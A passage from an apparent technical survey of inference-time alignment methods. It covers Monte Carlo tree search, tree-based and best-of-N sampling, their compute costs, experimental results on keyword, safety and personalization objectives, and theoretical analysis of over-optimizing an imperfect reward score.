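Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps its branches and updates their estimated values as the search gathers evidence, whereas the methods described so far never return to a branch they have dropped. MCTS became famous as part of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to text in a method called PPO-MCTS.

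PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm for training a language model on reward scores. It also trains a value function for the model, but developers usually discard that function. PPO-MCTS uses the trained language model to propose tokens and the value function to evaluate prefixes. Before committing to a token, it runs multiple simulations, each with four stages.

**Selection.** The program starts at the current prefix and moves down the tree until it reaches a node that it has not evaluated. At every node s it follows the token a with the highest value of

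Q(s, a) + c × p(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

In this formula, called PUCT, Q(s, a) is the current estimate of how good the response will be after token a, and p(a | s) is the base model's probability for that token. N(s) counts visits to the current node, N(s′) counts visits to the node that a leads to, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for tokens that have high probability under the base model but that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with each visit to s′.

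**Expansion.** The program adds the k likeliest next tokens below the selected node as new, unexplored children.

**Evaluation.** The value function predicts the final score from the selected prefix. If the response is already complete, the reward model scores it instead.

**Backup.** The program carries the result back up to the root. Every node on the path gets one more visit, and its value becomes the average of its children's Q values, weighted by their visits. (Each Q also includes a penalty for tokens on which the trained model has drifted from its original version.)

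One of Liu and colleagues' examples asks for a cheerful continuation of "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one". The language model's most likely next word is "bad", which leads to a gloomy sentence, but the search selects "person". An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose c = 1 and the node has had nine visits, one for its own evaluation and eight that continued to its children.

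| Next token | Probability p | Visits | Q | PUCT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.6 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.46 |
| person | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 3/3 = 0.70 |
| problem | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.2 × 3/1 = **0.90** |

The search tries "problem" next, even though "person" has the higher Q, because "problem" has not been visited yet. Suppose the value function returns 0.1. The PUCT value of "problem" falls to 0.42, the average value of the parent falls from 0.275 to 0.256, and the next simulation goes to "person", now at 0.71. After enough simulations, the best branch has most of the visits. The program then chooses the token by its number of visits, which is more reliable than Q because a single evaluation that is too high can inflate the Q of a rarely visited token.

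The scale of the scores also matters. In PPO-MCTS, Q values can be in the tens. When the researchers started untried tokens at zero, as standard MCTS does, the exploration term was too small to make up the difference, and the search became greedy decoding. PPO-MCTS instead starts each token at its parent's value, which is where the 0.3 for "problem" comes from.

*Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an older selection rule that has no term for the base model's probability. The rule adds c × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)), which is infinite for an untried action, so the search must try every child once before it repeats any. This is manageable with six candidate sentences, but with 50 candidate tokens at each of dozens of steps, the search uses much of its budget on tokens to which the base model assigns low probability.

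Liu and colleagues also tested which components matter. When they asked for positive continuations of negative prompts, the language model alone succeeded 52% of the time. Using the value function to choose tokens one by one, without a tree and with fewer candidates, raised this to 62%. The full search reached 87%, or 81% when the ordinary reward model replaced the value function, so a reward model trained on finished text can be useful on prefixes. It may have done much better here than in TreeBoN because sentiment tends to show early in a sentence. On a chatbot task, the same replacement gave a slightly lower average reward than no search.

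A user with a hand-written feedback function has no value function, but classic MCTS does not need one. At the evaluation stage, the base model finishes the response and the feedback function scores it. One score is a noisy estimate, but the backup stage averages many of them to build value estimates as the search runs. The drawback is that every simulation must generate a complete response.

Tree search can also combine results by taking the maximum instead of the average. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues recommend backing up the maximum for code, where a reliable test identifies success and one working program is enough. They recommend the average for mathematics, where scores vary more. With noisy scores, the maximum would favor the branch whose score was too high by chance.

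TS-LLM includes two versions of MCTS. The first searches, commits to a step and continues from there. The second starts every simulation from the original prompt, so it can abandon an early step at any time. The second version did better on Game24, solving 71.3% of problems compared with 63.3% for the first. On grade-school mathematics it did worse, solving 47.8% compared with 51.9%, and it generated about 3,400 tokens per problem compared with 561.

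### Complete drafts as nodes

Each node can also be a complete response. The base model writes a draft, the feedback function scores it, and the base model then revises it in several ways. Each revision becomes a child of that draft. Wei and colleagues describe two such systems, MCTSr and LLaMA-Berry, and point out that the task changes from finding the best path through a tree to finding the best node in it.

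The product description in the previous section had to contain three specific words and stay within 60 words in total. A first draft contains two of the three and scores 0.67. One revision adds the third but runs to 70 words and scores 0. Another adds it and cuts a sentence elsewhere, and scores 1. If neither had worked, the search could have returned to the first draft and generated another revision of it.

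This design avoids the problem of partial scores because the function receives only finished text. It can also use written comments to guide the base model's changes. RethinkMCTS, another system in the survey, gives the model feedback from failed code so that it can correct the reasoning behind the failure.

The search has to decide which draft to revise. A draft's own score is an incomplete guide, because a single correction may turn a mediocre draft into an excellent one. MCTSr therefore combines each draft's score with that of its best revision. LLaMA-Berry compares drafts in pairs and turns the wins and losses into an overall ranking, so it offers a way to use judges that can compare responses but not score them.

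The drawback is that each node requires a whole new response, even if the revision changes only one word, so the tree is small. The feedback also arrives late, because the function cannot detect an error in the first line until the full draft is written.

### The single best response, or a sample of good ones

Most of these methods look for the response with the highest score. An alternative is to sample a response from the target distribution in the first section, where each response's probability is proportional to its base-model probability times exp(score / β). The following invented example has only three possible responses.

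| Response | Base probability | Score | Sampled, β = 1 | Sampled, β = 0.5 | Maximised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 | 40% | 13% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 2 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| C | 5% | 3 | 21% | 52% | 100% |

A search for the maximum returns C whenever it finds C, which is the right result if C deserves its score of 3. If the feedback function scored C wrongly, the search still returns it every time, while a sampler with β = 1 returns it about one time in five. Sampling also gives variety to a user who wants several drafts to choose from.

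*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a tree search for each purpose. The methods are for diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image or a text remains. A node is a partly denoised sample, and a leaf is a finished one. The methods aim to meet new, user-defined objectives without retraining the model.

Diffusion models also have the partial-score problem, because many methods guess the finished sample from the noisy one in a single step and score the guess. When Jain and colleagues tested this on a simple two-dimensional problem, the guesses were close to random at the noisiest stages, when the most important choices are still open. Their search instead runs each new branch to the end, scores the finished sample and passes the score back up the tree. It reuses the tree for later samples, so the estimates continue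 to improve.

The backup rule uses a "soft" value, which lies between an average and a maximum:

V(node) = β × log [ average of exp(r / β) over the possible endings ]

In Rashid and colleagues' counterexample, prefix A leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and prefix B always leads to 4. With β = 1, the soft value of A is 5.3, so the search prefers A. With β = 10, it is 1.7, so the search prefers B. As β increases, the search values a prefix less by its best ending and more by its average ending.

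The sampling version, DTS, picks branches at random, favoring those with higher soft values. Jain and colleagues prove that its samples approach the target distribution as the number of completed runs goes to infinity. The search version, DTS*, always takes the most promising branch, with a bonus for rarely visited branches. On text-to-image generation and text completion, DTS* matched best-of-N with up to five times less compute. Because a soft value counts all the endings below a branch, DTS* favors regions with many good samples over a single isolated peak, which Jain and colleagues argue helps avoid over-optimization.

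### What search costs

Wei and colleagues propose a common way to estimate the computation behind a response:

cost ≈ 2 × (base-model parameters × tokens) + 2 × (evaluator parameters × tokens) + verification

Verification covers work such as running tests. The second term is easy to underestimate. If an 8-billion-parameter base model writes 10,000 tokens during a search and a 70-billion-parameter judge reads each one once, the judge uses almost nine times as much computation as the base model. Wei and colleagues suggest that evaluation should take roughly 20–30% of the total. When evaluation takes most of the computation, too little is left for exploration, and they recommend reranking a few complete responses instead.

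Rashid and colleagues counted the calls that several methods made to write short summaries of Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter base model.

| Method | Base-model calls per summary | Scoring calls per summary | Minutes for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 |
| Controlled decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 |

The base model alone took two minutes. ARGS and controlled decoding score ten candidates for every token they keep, which causes most of the delay. CARDS makes few scoring calls, but the base model has to rewrite many rejected segments. FaRMA is fast because its value function rates every possible next token in a single call, much as a language model computes all the next-token probabilities at once. A hand-written function or an ordinary reward model can't do this, so a user with custom feedback should expect running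 times closer to those at the top of the table.

Lookahead takes even more computation. With DeAL's keyword settings, a 100-token response can require up to 32,000 draft tokens and 1,000 calls to the feedback function. The same number of tokens would be enough for best-of-320, which needs only 320 calls. Huang and colleagues suggest that a smaller model could write the drafts. PPO-MCTS ran 50 simulations for every token, each with one call to the language model and one to the value function. By a naive count, this makes it 100 times slower than ordinary generation, but it saves some computation by reusing the part of the tree below the chosen token.

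Comparisons that ignore this extra computation overstate the advantage of tree search. Feng and colleagues gave plain sampling about as many tokens as their tree searches used. On grade-school mathematics, their best tree search solved 52.5% of the problems using 485 tokens per problem. Sampling several complete solutions and choosing the answer with the highest total score solved 52.3% using 500. On Game24, tree search solved 71.3% and sampling solved 50.6%, both using nearly 700 tokens per problem. These counts include only generated tokens, not the value function's computation.

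Latency, the time the user waits, can differ a great deal between methods that use the same total compute. Given enough hardware, best-of-N can generate all its responses at once, in little more time than one response takes. TreeBoN can do nearly the same, though it pauses three times to prune. MCTS is harder to speed up because each simulation uses the visit counts and values from earlier ones. Jain and colleagues partly avoid this by selecting a batch of nodes and completing them together.

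## Tests of whether search delivers what the user asked for

One way to test user-defined feedback is to change the objective, keep the base model fixed and check whether the responses meet the new objective. Researchers have tried this with required words, length limits, safety, sentiment and individual users' preferences. The value of such a test depends on who judges the responses. If the judge applies the same rule as the feedback function, a good result shows only that search raised the score it was maximising. Human raters, or a judge trained on different data, can also detect harm to qualities the function left out.

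### Required words and short summaries

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested DeAL on three small open models from 2023. Each model had to write a sentence containing three to five given keywords. The prompt always asked for the keywords, and in some runs search checked for them too. Search raised the share of sentences with every keyword from 0.62 to 0.80 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, from 0.71 to 0.85 for MPT-7B-Instruct and from 0.30 to 0.51 for Dolly-v2-3B. Falcon with search did better than MPT with the prompt alone.

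The same keyword check served as both the feedback function and the measure of success, so these figures cannot show side effects. They do show that search could often find a sentence with all the keywords by choosing among the base model's ten most likely tokens at each step, even when the model would not have written that sentence without search.

A second experiment separated the two. The models summarised 176 passages in at most ten words each, and search checked only the length. Human annotators judged whether each summary was faithful to the passage and rated its relevance and coherence from 1 to 5.

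| Model | Where the limit appeared | Within ten words | Faithful | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | Prompt | 0.16 | 0.79 | 4.21 | 4.72 |
| Falcon-7B | Search | 0.44 | 0.48 | 4.15 | 4.45 |
| Falcon-7B | Both | 0.73 | 0.72 | 4.04 | 4.66 |
| MPT-7B | Prompt | 0.03 | 0.86 | 4.66 | 4.93 |
| MPT-7B | Search | 0.53 | 0.79 | 4.34 | 4.83 |
| MPT-7B | Both | 0.53 | 0.86 | 4.31 | 4.97 |

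When Falcon's length limit was moved from the prompt to the search, more summaries met it, but about half of the summaries now contained something the passage did not support. Huang and colleagues explain that a model that doesn't know about the limit starts writing a long summary. Few of its five most likely next tokens then lead to a good short summary, so the search has to choose among poor options. Putting the limit in both the prompt and the search recovered most of the lost faithfulness, and the remaining difference from the prompt-only summaries was not statistically significant.

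Huang and colleagues also had ChatGPT-3.5 rate the summaries, and it rated all of them, including Falcon's, as highly factual. Without human raters, they would have missed the decline. A newer judge would probably do better, but the user would still have to ask it about faithfulness.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

For objectives that no short program can check, Huang and colleagues trained three reward models, each with 125 million parameters, on human comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset. They trained one on harmlessness comparisons, one on helpfulness comparisons, and one on both. They then used each reward model in a search to steer MPT-7B-Instruct. People judged the responses to HarmfulQ, a set of malicious questions, and to held-out prompts from HH-RLHF.

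The researchers also tried weighted sums of the first two reward models. The table gives the share of responses that people judged harmless or helpful.

| Guidance | Harmless (HarmfulQ) | Harmless (HH-RLHF) | Helpful (HH-RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Harmlessness reward only | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 harmlessness + 0.25 helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
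| 0.50 harmlessness + 0.50 helpfulness | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 harmlessness + 0.50 helpfulness | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| One reward model trained on both | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

(The weights in the sixth row are as published, though 0.50 may be a slip for 0.75.)

The responses followed whichever objective the user chose, harmlessness or helpfulness, but got worse on the other. Helpfulness fell from 0.33 to 0.23 with the harmlessness reward, and harmlessness on malicious questions fell from 0.43 to 0.20 with the helpfulness reward. A user's objective can therefore weaken a model's safety behaviour.

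Changing the weights moved the responses gradually between these extremes, but no weighted sum matched the reward model trained on both kinds of comparison. With the sum that reached the same helpfulness, 0.67, responses were harmless on only 0.43 of the malicious questions. This is probably because a fixed weight applies the same trade-off to every prompt, while a single model trained on both sets can learn to favor caution on malicious questions and helpfulness on ordinary ones. A user who combines two objectives may do better with a function that first checks what kind of request it is scoring.

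Reranking was much weaker than steering. Huang and colleagues generated complete candidates with beam search, which keeps several high-probability prefixes at each step, and then picked one using the harmlessness reward. This scored 0.40 on HarmfulQ, slightly below the score without guidance. They suggest that finding a well-behaved candidate is harder once the responses are complete. However, beam search tends to produce near-duplicates, and independent sampling might have provided a more varied set of candidates.

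Huang and colleagues also used the framework to compare search with training, applying the same joint reward model to Dolly-v2-3B through search and through reinforcement learning. Harmlessness on HarmfulQ rose from 0.33 to 0.80 with training and to 0.83 with search. Helpfulness rose from 0.43 to 0.70 with training but only to 0.53 with search. Using both gave 0.93 for harmlessness and 0.70 for helpfulness, so search improved harmlessness even after the model had trained on the same reward.

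### Tree search against best-of-N

These comparisons do not show whether tree search justifies its added complexity, since best-of-N is simpler and can use the same feedback. In 2024, Qiu and colleagues compared TreeBoN with best-of-128 at equal compute, using models built on Llama 3 8B. They took 100 prompts from each of several datasets, repeated most of the tests with three random seeds, and had GPT-4 pick the better response in each pair. A win rate of 50% would indicate no difference.

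With responses of up to 192 tokens, TreeBoN won at least 60% of comparisons on every dataset. Its highest win rate was 65%, on TutorEval, a set of questions about textbook material. Win rates were similar at 384 tokens. A tree with eight openings instead of 128 used 6.3% of the compute and still won 55% of comparisons against best-of-128.

That last result may reflect best-of-N as much as the tree. In another comparison, with 16 candidates for each method and 384 tokens, TreeBoN also won about 55% of the time. If a tree of eight does as well against best-of-128 as a tree of 16 does against best-of-16, the additional 112 samples probably did little to improve best-of-N's responses by GPT-4's ratings. The standard error is close to three points, so neither 55% result is far from a tie.

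TreeBoN also needs a preference-tuned model to score its prefixes, and a user who has that model could generate responses with it directly. Qiu and colleagues tested one version of this by comparing TreeBoN with a beam search of width 128 that used the tuned model's own probabilities. TreeBoN with 64 openings won 55% of comparisons at 192 tokens and 58% at 384. When they used those probabilities as TreeBoN's prefix score, instead of the log-ratio between the tuned and original models, its win rate fell from 62% to 22%. The tuned model evidently assigns high probability to some text that tuning did not make more likely.

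Answers to math problems can be checked without relying on taste. Qiu and colleagues tested search on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a process reward model that rates each step of a solution. With a limit of 192 tokens, TreeBoN solved 51.0% of the problems and best-of-128 solved 43.7%. With 384 tokens, TreeBoN solved 95.7% and best-of-128 solved 97.3%. Pruning helped when the token limit was tight, but with room for complete solutions and a good scorer, best-of-N already solved nearly all the problems.

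*Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes DARWIN, a method that searches over the user's instruction as well as the response. DARWIN rewrites the instruction in several ways and starts a response to each version. Every 40 tokens, a reward model scores the partial responses, and DARWIN replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. It then carries the versions of the instruction that most often lead to high scores into the next round.

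The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares responses to 805 questions with answers that GPT-4 wrote earlier. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades conversations on a ten-point scale. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each search method produced 15 responses per question.

| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
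|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 25.3% | 26.0% | not given | 8.1 |
| Best-of-N | 30.7% | 29.9% | 2,023 | **8.67** |
| Replacement only | 27.2% | **32.6%** | 1,715 | 8.30 |
| Rewritten instructions + best-of-N | 32.4% | 26.7% | 2,472 | 8.36 |
| DARWIN | **33.9%** | 30.5% | 2,211 | 8.40 |

Different search methods have the highest raw and length-controlled win rates. Rewriting the instruction led to longer answers, which raised the raw win rate but not the length-controlled one. Replacing weak prefixes had the opposite effect. No one specified length as an objective, but it varied by hundreds of characters between search methods with the same reward model. DARWIN's advantage over best-of-N is about three points if length counts as quality and less than one point if it does not.

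Hung and colleagues also tested ARGS, which adds a reward to every token choice. Its raw win rate on the same model was 20.4%, lower than with no search. Adding lookahead to DARWIN did not improve it, and DARWIN needed a strong reward model to work well.

Steering can even fail to raise the proxy reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested controlled decoding, which uses a trained value function to choose tokens, on 1,000 prompts. Under a Skywork reward model, performance fell quickly as the weight on the reward increased, with a noticeable drop even at small weights. Under another reward model, UltraRM, it hardly improved. Doubling the value function's training data to 20,000 examples did not help. The paper's explanation is that the value function generalises poorly to new text. ARGS avoids this problem by calling the reward model directly, but the DARWIN comparison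 shows that it has other problems.

### Small models as guides

A user who cannot train a large model may still be able to tune a small one. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a small tuned model and its untuned original to guide a larger model through Monte Carlo tree search. The large model generates the text, which is scored by the log-ratio of the probabilities the two small models assign to it. A separate "gold" reward model, not used in the search, then evaluates the results.

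Two versions of GPT-2, each with 124 million parameters, guided the search in the tests on film-review sentiment and summaries of Reddit posts. Search raised Llama3-8B's average summary score from 1.89 to 2.19. If the judge's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that 0.30 gain means raters would prefer the new summary about 57% of the time. On sentiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.79 with tree search and 4.36 with the next-best method, a beam search that scores chunks of text with the same small models.

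Ding and colleagues pass the highest score back up the tree instead of the average. Averaging the scores of each node's children lowered Llama3-8B's sentiment score from 4.80 to 3.29 and its summary score from 2.18 to 1.46. For these tasks, it seems better to search for one excellent response.

General instructions were harder. In this test, the guides were Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and two different reward models scored the responses of eight larger models. The table shows the first reward model's scores for four of the eight.

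| Larger model | No search | Best-of-N | Beam search | W2S-AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.75 | **1.33** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.45 | 1.49 | **1.67** | 1.51 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.68 | −1.28 | −0.56 | **−0.10** |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.90 | **1.13** | 0.97 |

W2S-AlignTree scored higher than the unguided model in all 16 combinations of model and judge, and had the highest score in 12. Beam search scored highest in the other four, all on the two instruction-tuned models. Best-of-N selected responses with the same small guides but scored below the unguided model in five combinations. Agreement between two judges makes these results more convincing than one judge's scores would be, but both judges are reward models and may favor the same styles.

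Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the small guide, scored 0.64 under the first judge when answering by itself. This is well above Llama3-8B's score after the full search, so a user of Llama3-8B would have got better-rated answers from the guide alone, with a fraction of the computation. The search makes more sense for a model such as Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher than its guide before the search and higher still after it.

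### One person's preferences

The objectives so far were ones that many people share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, let the user write a preference in plain English, such as a dislike of games from someone who wants enjoyable ways to study mathematics. They need no reward model. They compare how probable the base model finds a response with and without the preference in its prompt:

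score(y) = log P(y | question) + λ × log [ P(y | question, preference) / P(y | question) ]

At λ = 1, this is the model's ordinary log-probability for the response given the preference. A larger λ amplifies the difference the preference makes. Suppose a response about maths games has a log-probability of −40 without the preference and −42 with it, while one about study groups has −44 without it and −43 with it. At λ = 1, the maths games response scores higher, with −42 against −43. At λ = 20, the researchers' usual setting, the study groups response scores higher, with −24 against −80.

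PrefEval tests whether a model respects preferences that came up earlier in a conversation, and another language model grades the answers. When the user had stated the preference outright, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 67.0 without search, 74.1 with best-of-16 and 77.7 with a tree search of roughly equal compute. Best-of-16 with the base model as its own judge reached only 69.0. When the user had only implied the preference, tree search raised the score by more than half, but it remained low, going from 12.0 to 19.1.

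In role-play conversations, tree search scored slightly lower than best-of-16 (3.03 against 3.07), and the score without search was 2.97. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the character drifts because tree search favors varied continuations. A bigger problem was having other conversation between the stated preference and the question. With five turns in between, the unguided score dropped from 67.0 to 13.3, and tree search raised it only to 33.4. With 100 turns, the unguided score was 4.0 and the tree search score was 7.2. The feedback comes from the preference's effect on the base model, so it weakens as the conversation moves on and that effect fades. Repeating the preference next to the question would therefore probably help more than additional search.

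As λ increased, placing more emphasis on the user's preference, PrefEval scores first rose and then fell because the search gave too little weight to the question itself. The differences between λ = 3 and λ = 50 were small compared with the gain over other methods, so a user would not need to tune λ carefully.

Some preferences are hard to put into a sentence, such as how a person writes. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, generated many candidates with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared each with text the user had actually written, using ROUGE-L, which counts words that two texts share in the same order. Selecting the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score gave closer matches as the number of candidates grew, though adding candidates can never lower the best score. When four general reward models were used to select from the same candidates, the match stopped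 improving almost immediately, even though closer matches were available.

Ma and colleagues then trained a small ranking model, with 1 to 30 million parameters, that takes the base model's internal state as input. It chose better than all four reward models on each of nine datasets, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same examples did better still. Since the ranking model was trained to predict ROUGE-L, success on ROUGE-L proves little by itself, so the researchers also checked the results with BLEU, which they had not used in training. The improvement remained. But BLEU also counts shared words, so the two measures show only that the responses resembled the user's own writing, not that the user would have liked them better.

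*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma et al.) found that larger models were not reliably better at judging an individual's preferences, so switching to a larger judge may not help.

One person's preferences can also conflict from one request to another. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) describes a user who preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for last-minute exam tips. Another user wanted a neutral, factual summary of a story about wedding invitations but a detailed narrative of an insurance dispute. A single function that rewards numbered lists would suit the first user's cooking request but not the request for exam tips. *EXACT* finds the user's most similar past request and adds the preferences from that request to the prompt. *T-POP* (2025) still uses search, but learns its reward function during use from the user's choices between pairs of responses. The user doesn't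 have to write a function, but the learned function would need to take the topic into account for someone whose preferences vary in this way.

### Stronger base models

All of these experiments used small base models. Even the 2026 tests of personal preferences used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Current frontier models follow written instructions far better, so search has fewer failures to correct. The keyword results are consistent with this. Dolly, the weakest of the three models, gained 21 points from search, and MPT, the strongest, gained 14.

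Other results suggest that the benefit doesn't necessarily disappear as models improve. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started higher than Qwen on PrefEval's stated preferences, at 74.6, and Zhang and colleagues' tree search still added 11.8 points. Hung and colleagues ran DARWIN on two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already tuned on preferences. The raw win rates rose from about 36% and 37% to 49% and 50%, a larger gain than on the original model. Longer responses may again explain some of that gain, since Hung and colleagues did not report length-controlled figures for the tuned models.

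## What theory says about searching with an imperfect score

In several of the steering tests, search improved one quality but damaged another. A small mathematical model lets us calculate when more search starts to do harm.

Suppose a feedback function gives the base model's responses scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Scores up to 0.95 equal the response's true reward. Responses that score above 0.95 all have a true reward of 0, like the product description that reads "battery warranty price". This function would do well in an ordinary test, because it puts about 90% of random pairs in the right order.

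Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N samples. All N scores fall below u with probability u^N, so the winner's score has the density N × u^(N−1). The expected true reward is the average of u under this density, counting only scores up to 0.95:

expected true reward = ∫₀^0.95 u × N u^(N−1) du = N/(N+1) × 0.95^(N+1)

The mean proxy score is N/(N+1).

| N | Mean proxy score | Expected true reward | Chance that the winner is worthless | KL divergence |
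|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | **0.62** | 19% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 34% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 56% | 1.84 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 81% | 2.50 |

The true reward peaks at four samples. Beyond that, the proxy score keeps rising, but the selected response is increasingly likely to come from the faulty 5%. If only the top 0.5% of responses were worthless, the true reward would peak at 0.87, with N = 14. In this model the best N is roughly one over the square root of the faulty share, so cutting that share tenfold only about triples the best N.

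The last column gives the distance that selection has moved from the base model:

KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula follows from the same density. The divergence grows slowly with N, reaching only 5.9 at 1,000 samples. The formula assumes that no two responses have the same score, so the real divergence is smaller when there are ties. For example, it would be zero for every N if the base model always wrote the same response.

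### One turning point, or none

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the decline to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest-scoring response has often received too high a score, just as the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

Their formal definition covers any search method with one setting, θ, that controls how hard it searches. For best-of-N, θ is N. Raising θ must raise both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if, for some value of θ, the true reward is lower at every higher value. They call the point where the decline begins the hacking threshold, which is N = 4 in the example above.

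Khalaf and colleagues then prove that, under certain conditions, the true reward follows one of four patterns: it only rises, only falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

| Pattern | True reward as search increases | A scorer that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | One with random errors, whose higher scores still indicate better responses on average |
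| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | One that is reliable except for its highest scores |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | One that prefers confident wrong answers to cautious ones, but correct answers to both |
| Immediate decline | Falls | One that rewards length when the user wants brevity |

The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is misleading because steady improvement is one of the four patterns. As N grows, best-of-N returns responses closer to the top of the score range, so the true reward approaches that of the highest-scoring responses. If the responses above 0.95 in the example had a true reward of 0.95 instead of 0, more samples would always help. Decline is inevitable only when the highest-scoring responses are worse than those a more moderate search returns.

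As published, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Take a true reward of 1 for responses that the proxy ranks between 0.3 and 0.9, 1 again above 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

0.9^N − 0.3^N + 1 − 0.999^N

This rises from 0.60 to 0.72 at N = 2, falls to about 0.05 near N = 45 and recovers to 0.63 by N = 1,000. The proof uses a result about sign changes that requires a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with the search setting. For best-of-N, the conclusion still holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That assumption is reasonable for many scorers but not guaranteed.

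### Finding the threshold

If there is only one peak, a program can find it. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, starts from a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile, u, and looks for the N at which a small increase no longer changes the expected true reward r:

∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

In the example with evenly spread scores, the solution is N = 3.94, which the algorithm rounds to 4.

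HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. At the best λ, the proxy score is no longer correlated with the true reward among the responses the method returns. Tuning λ lets a user keep a large pool of candidates without always taking the top one.

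A third method, best-of-Poisson, draws the number of samples at random (one plus a Poisson variable) and returns the highest-scoring response. With evenly spread scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the minimum possible for the same average score. It therefore comes very close to the reweighted distribution that KL-penalised training aims for, using only sampling and one adjustable setting.

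However, HedgeTune needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a language model judge or a reward model that is too expensive to use in every search. Users with their own feedback function could rate some responses by hand, but the threshold depends mostly on responses with very high proxy scores, which are rare. About five of 100 rated responses would fall in the example's faulty region. If that region held only 0.5% of responses, the sample would probably include none of them, and the calibration would then set the amount of search far too high.

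### Base-model coverage and the scorer's error

HedgeTune finds a good N for a particular scorer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much any method can achieve when all it knows about the scorer's accuracy is an average error. (This is a different team from the one that developed DeAL.) They measure the error as

ε² = average of (proxy reward − true reward)² over the base model's responses

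They judge a method by its regret, the amount by which its average true reward falls short of that of a better distribution of responses, π*. The other important quantity is how well the base model covers π*:

C = average of π*(y) / P(y) over responses y drawn from π*

A large C means poor coverage. Suppose 5% of the base model's responses are good and π* produces only those, in their original proportions. Each good response is then 20 times as likely under π* as under the base model, so C = 20.

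Huang and colleagues prove that for every method of sampling and scoring, and for any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a case in which

regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 20, a reward scale from 0 to 1 and a typical error of ε = 0.1, the regret is at least 0.11. If only 1% of responses are good, the regret is at least 0.25. Extra computation cannot reduce this regret, because it comes from missing information. The typical error is an average over everything the base model writes, so nearly all of the error could fall on the few good responses. If 5% of responses are good, the scorer could be off by 0.45 on every one of them and still have ε = 0.1.

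This bound describes the worst case, and a real scorer may be much more accurate on good responses. But the bound shows why a scorer's accuracy on typical responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on the best ones, especially when the base model rarely produces them.

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the regret. Leaving out constant factors, and with R for the top of the reward scale, it is

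R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

As N grows, the risk of not having sampled a good response shrinks, but the risk of choosing a bad response with an inflated score grows. Best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it was under the base model, including a rare one that is scored too highly. With ε = 0.1, the term for this second risk is 0.2 at N = 4 and reaches 1, the whole reward scale, at N = 100. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret does grow this way.

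A user can choose N to balance the two risks, but this doesn't achieve the best possible guarantee, because the same N must be large enough to find rare good responses and small enough to avoid rare errors. The regret of tuned best-of-N can shrink only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the regret of the best methods shrinks in proportion to ε. For ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 compared with 0.001, before accounting for constants and coverage.

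### Separating the amount of search from the amount of trust

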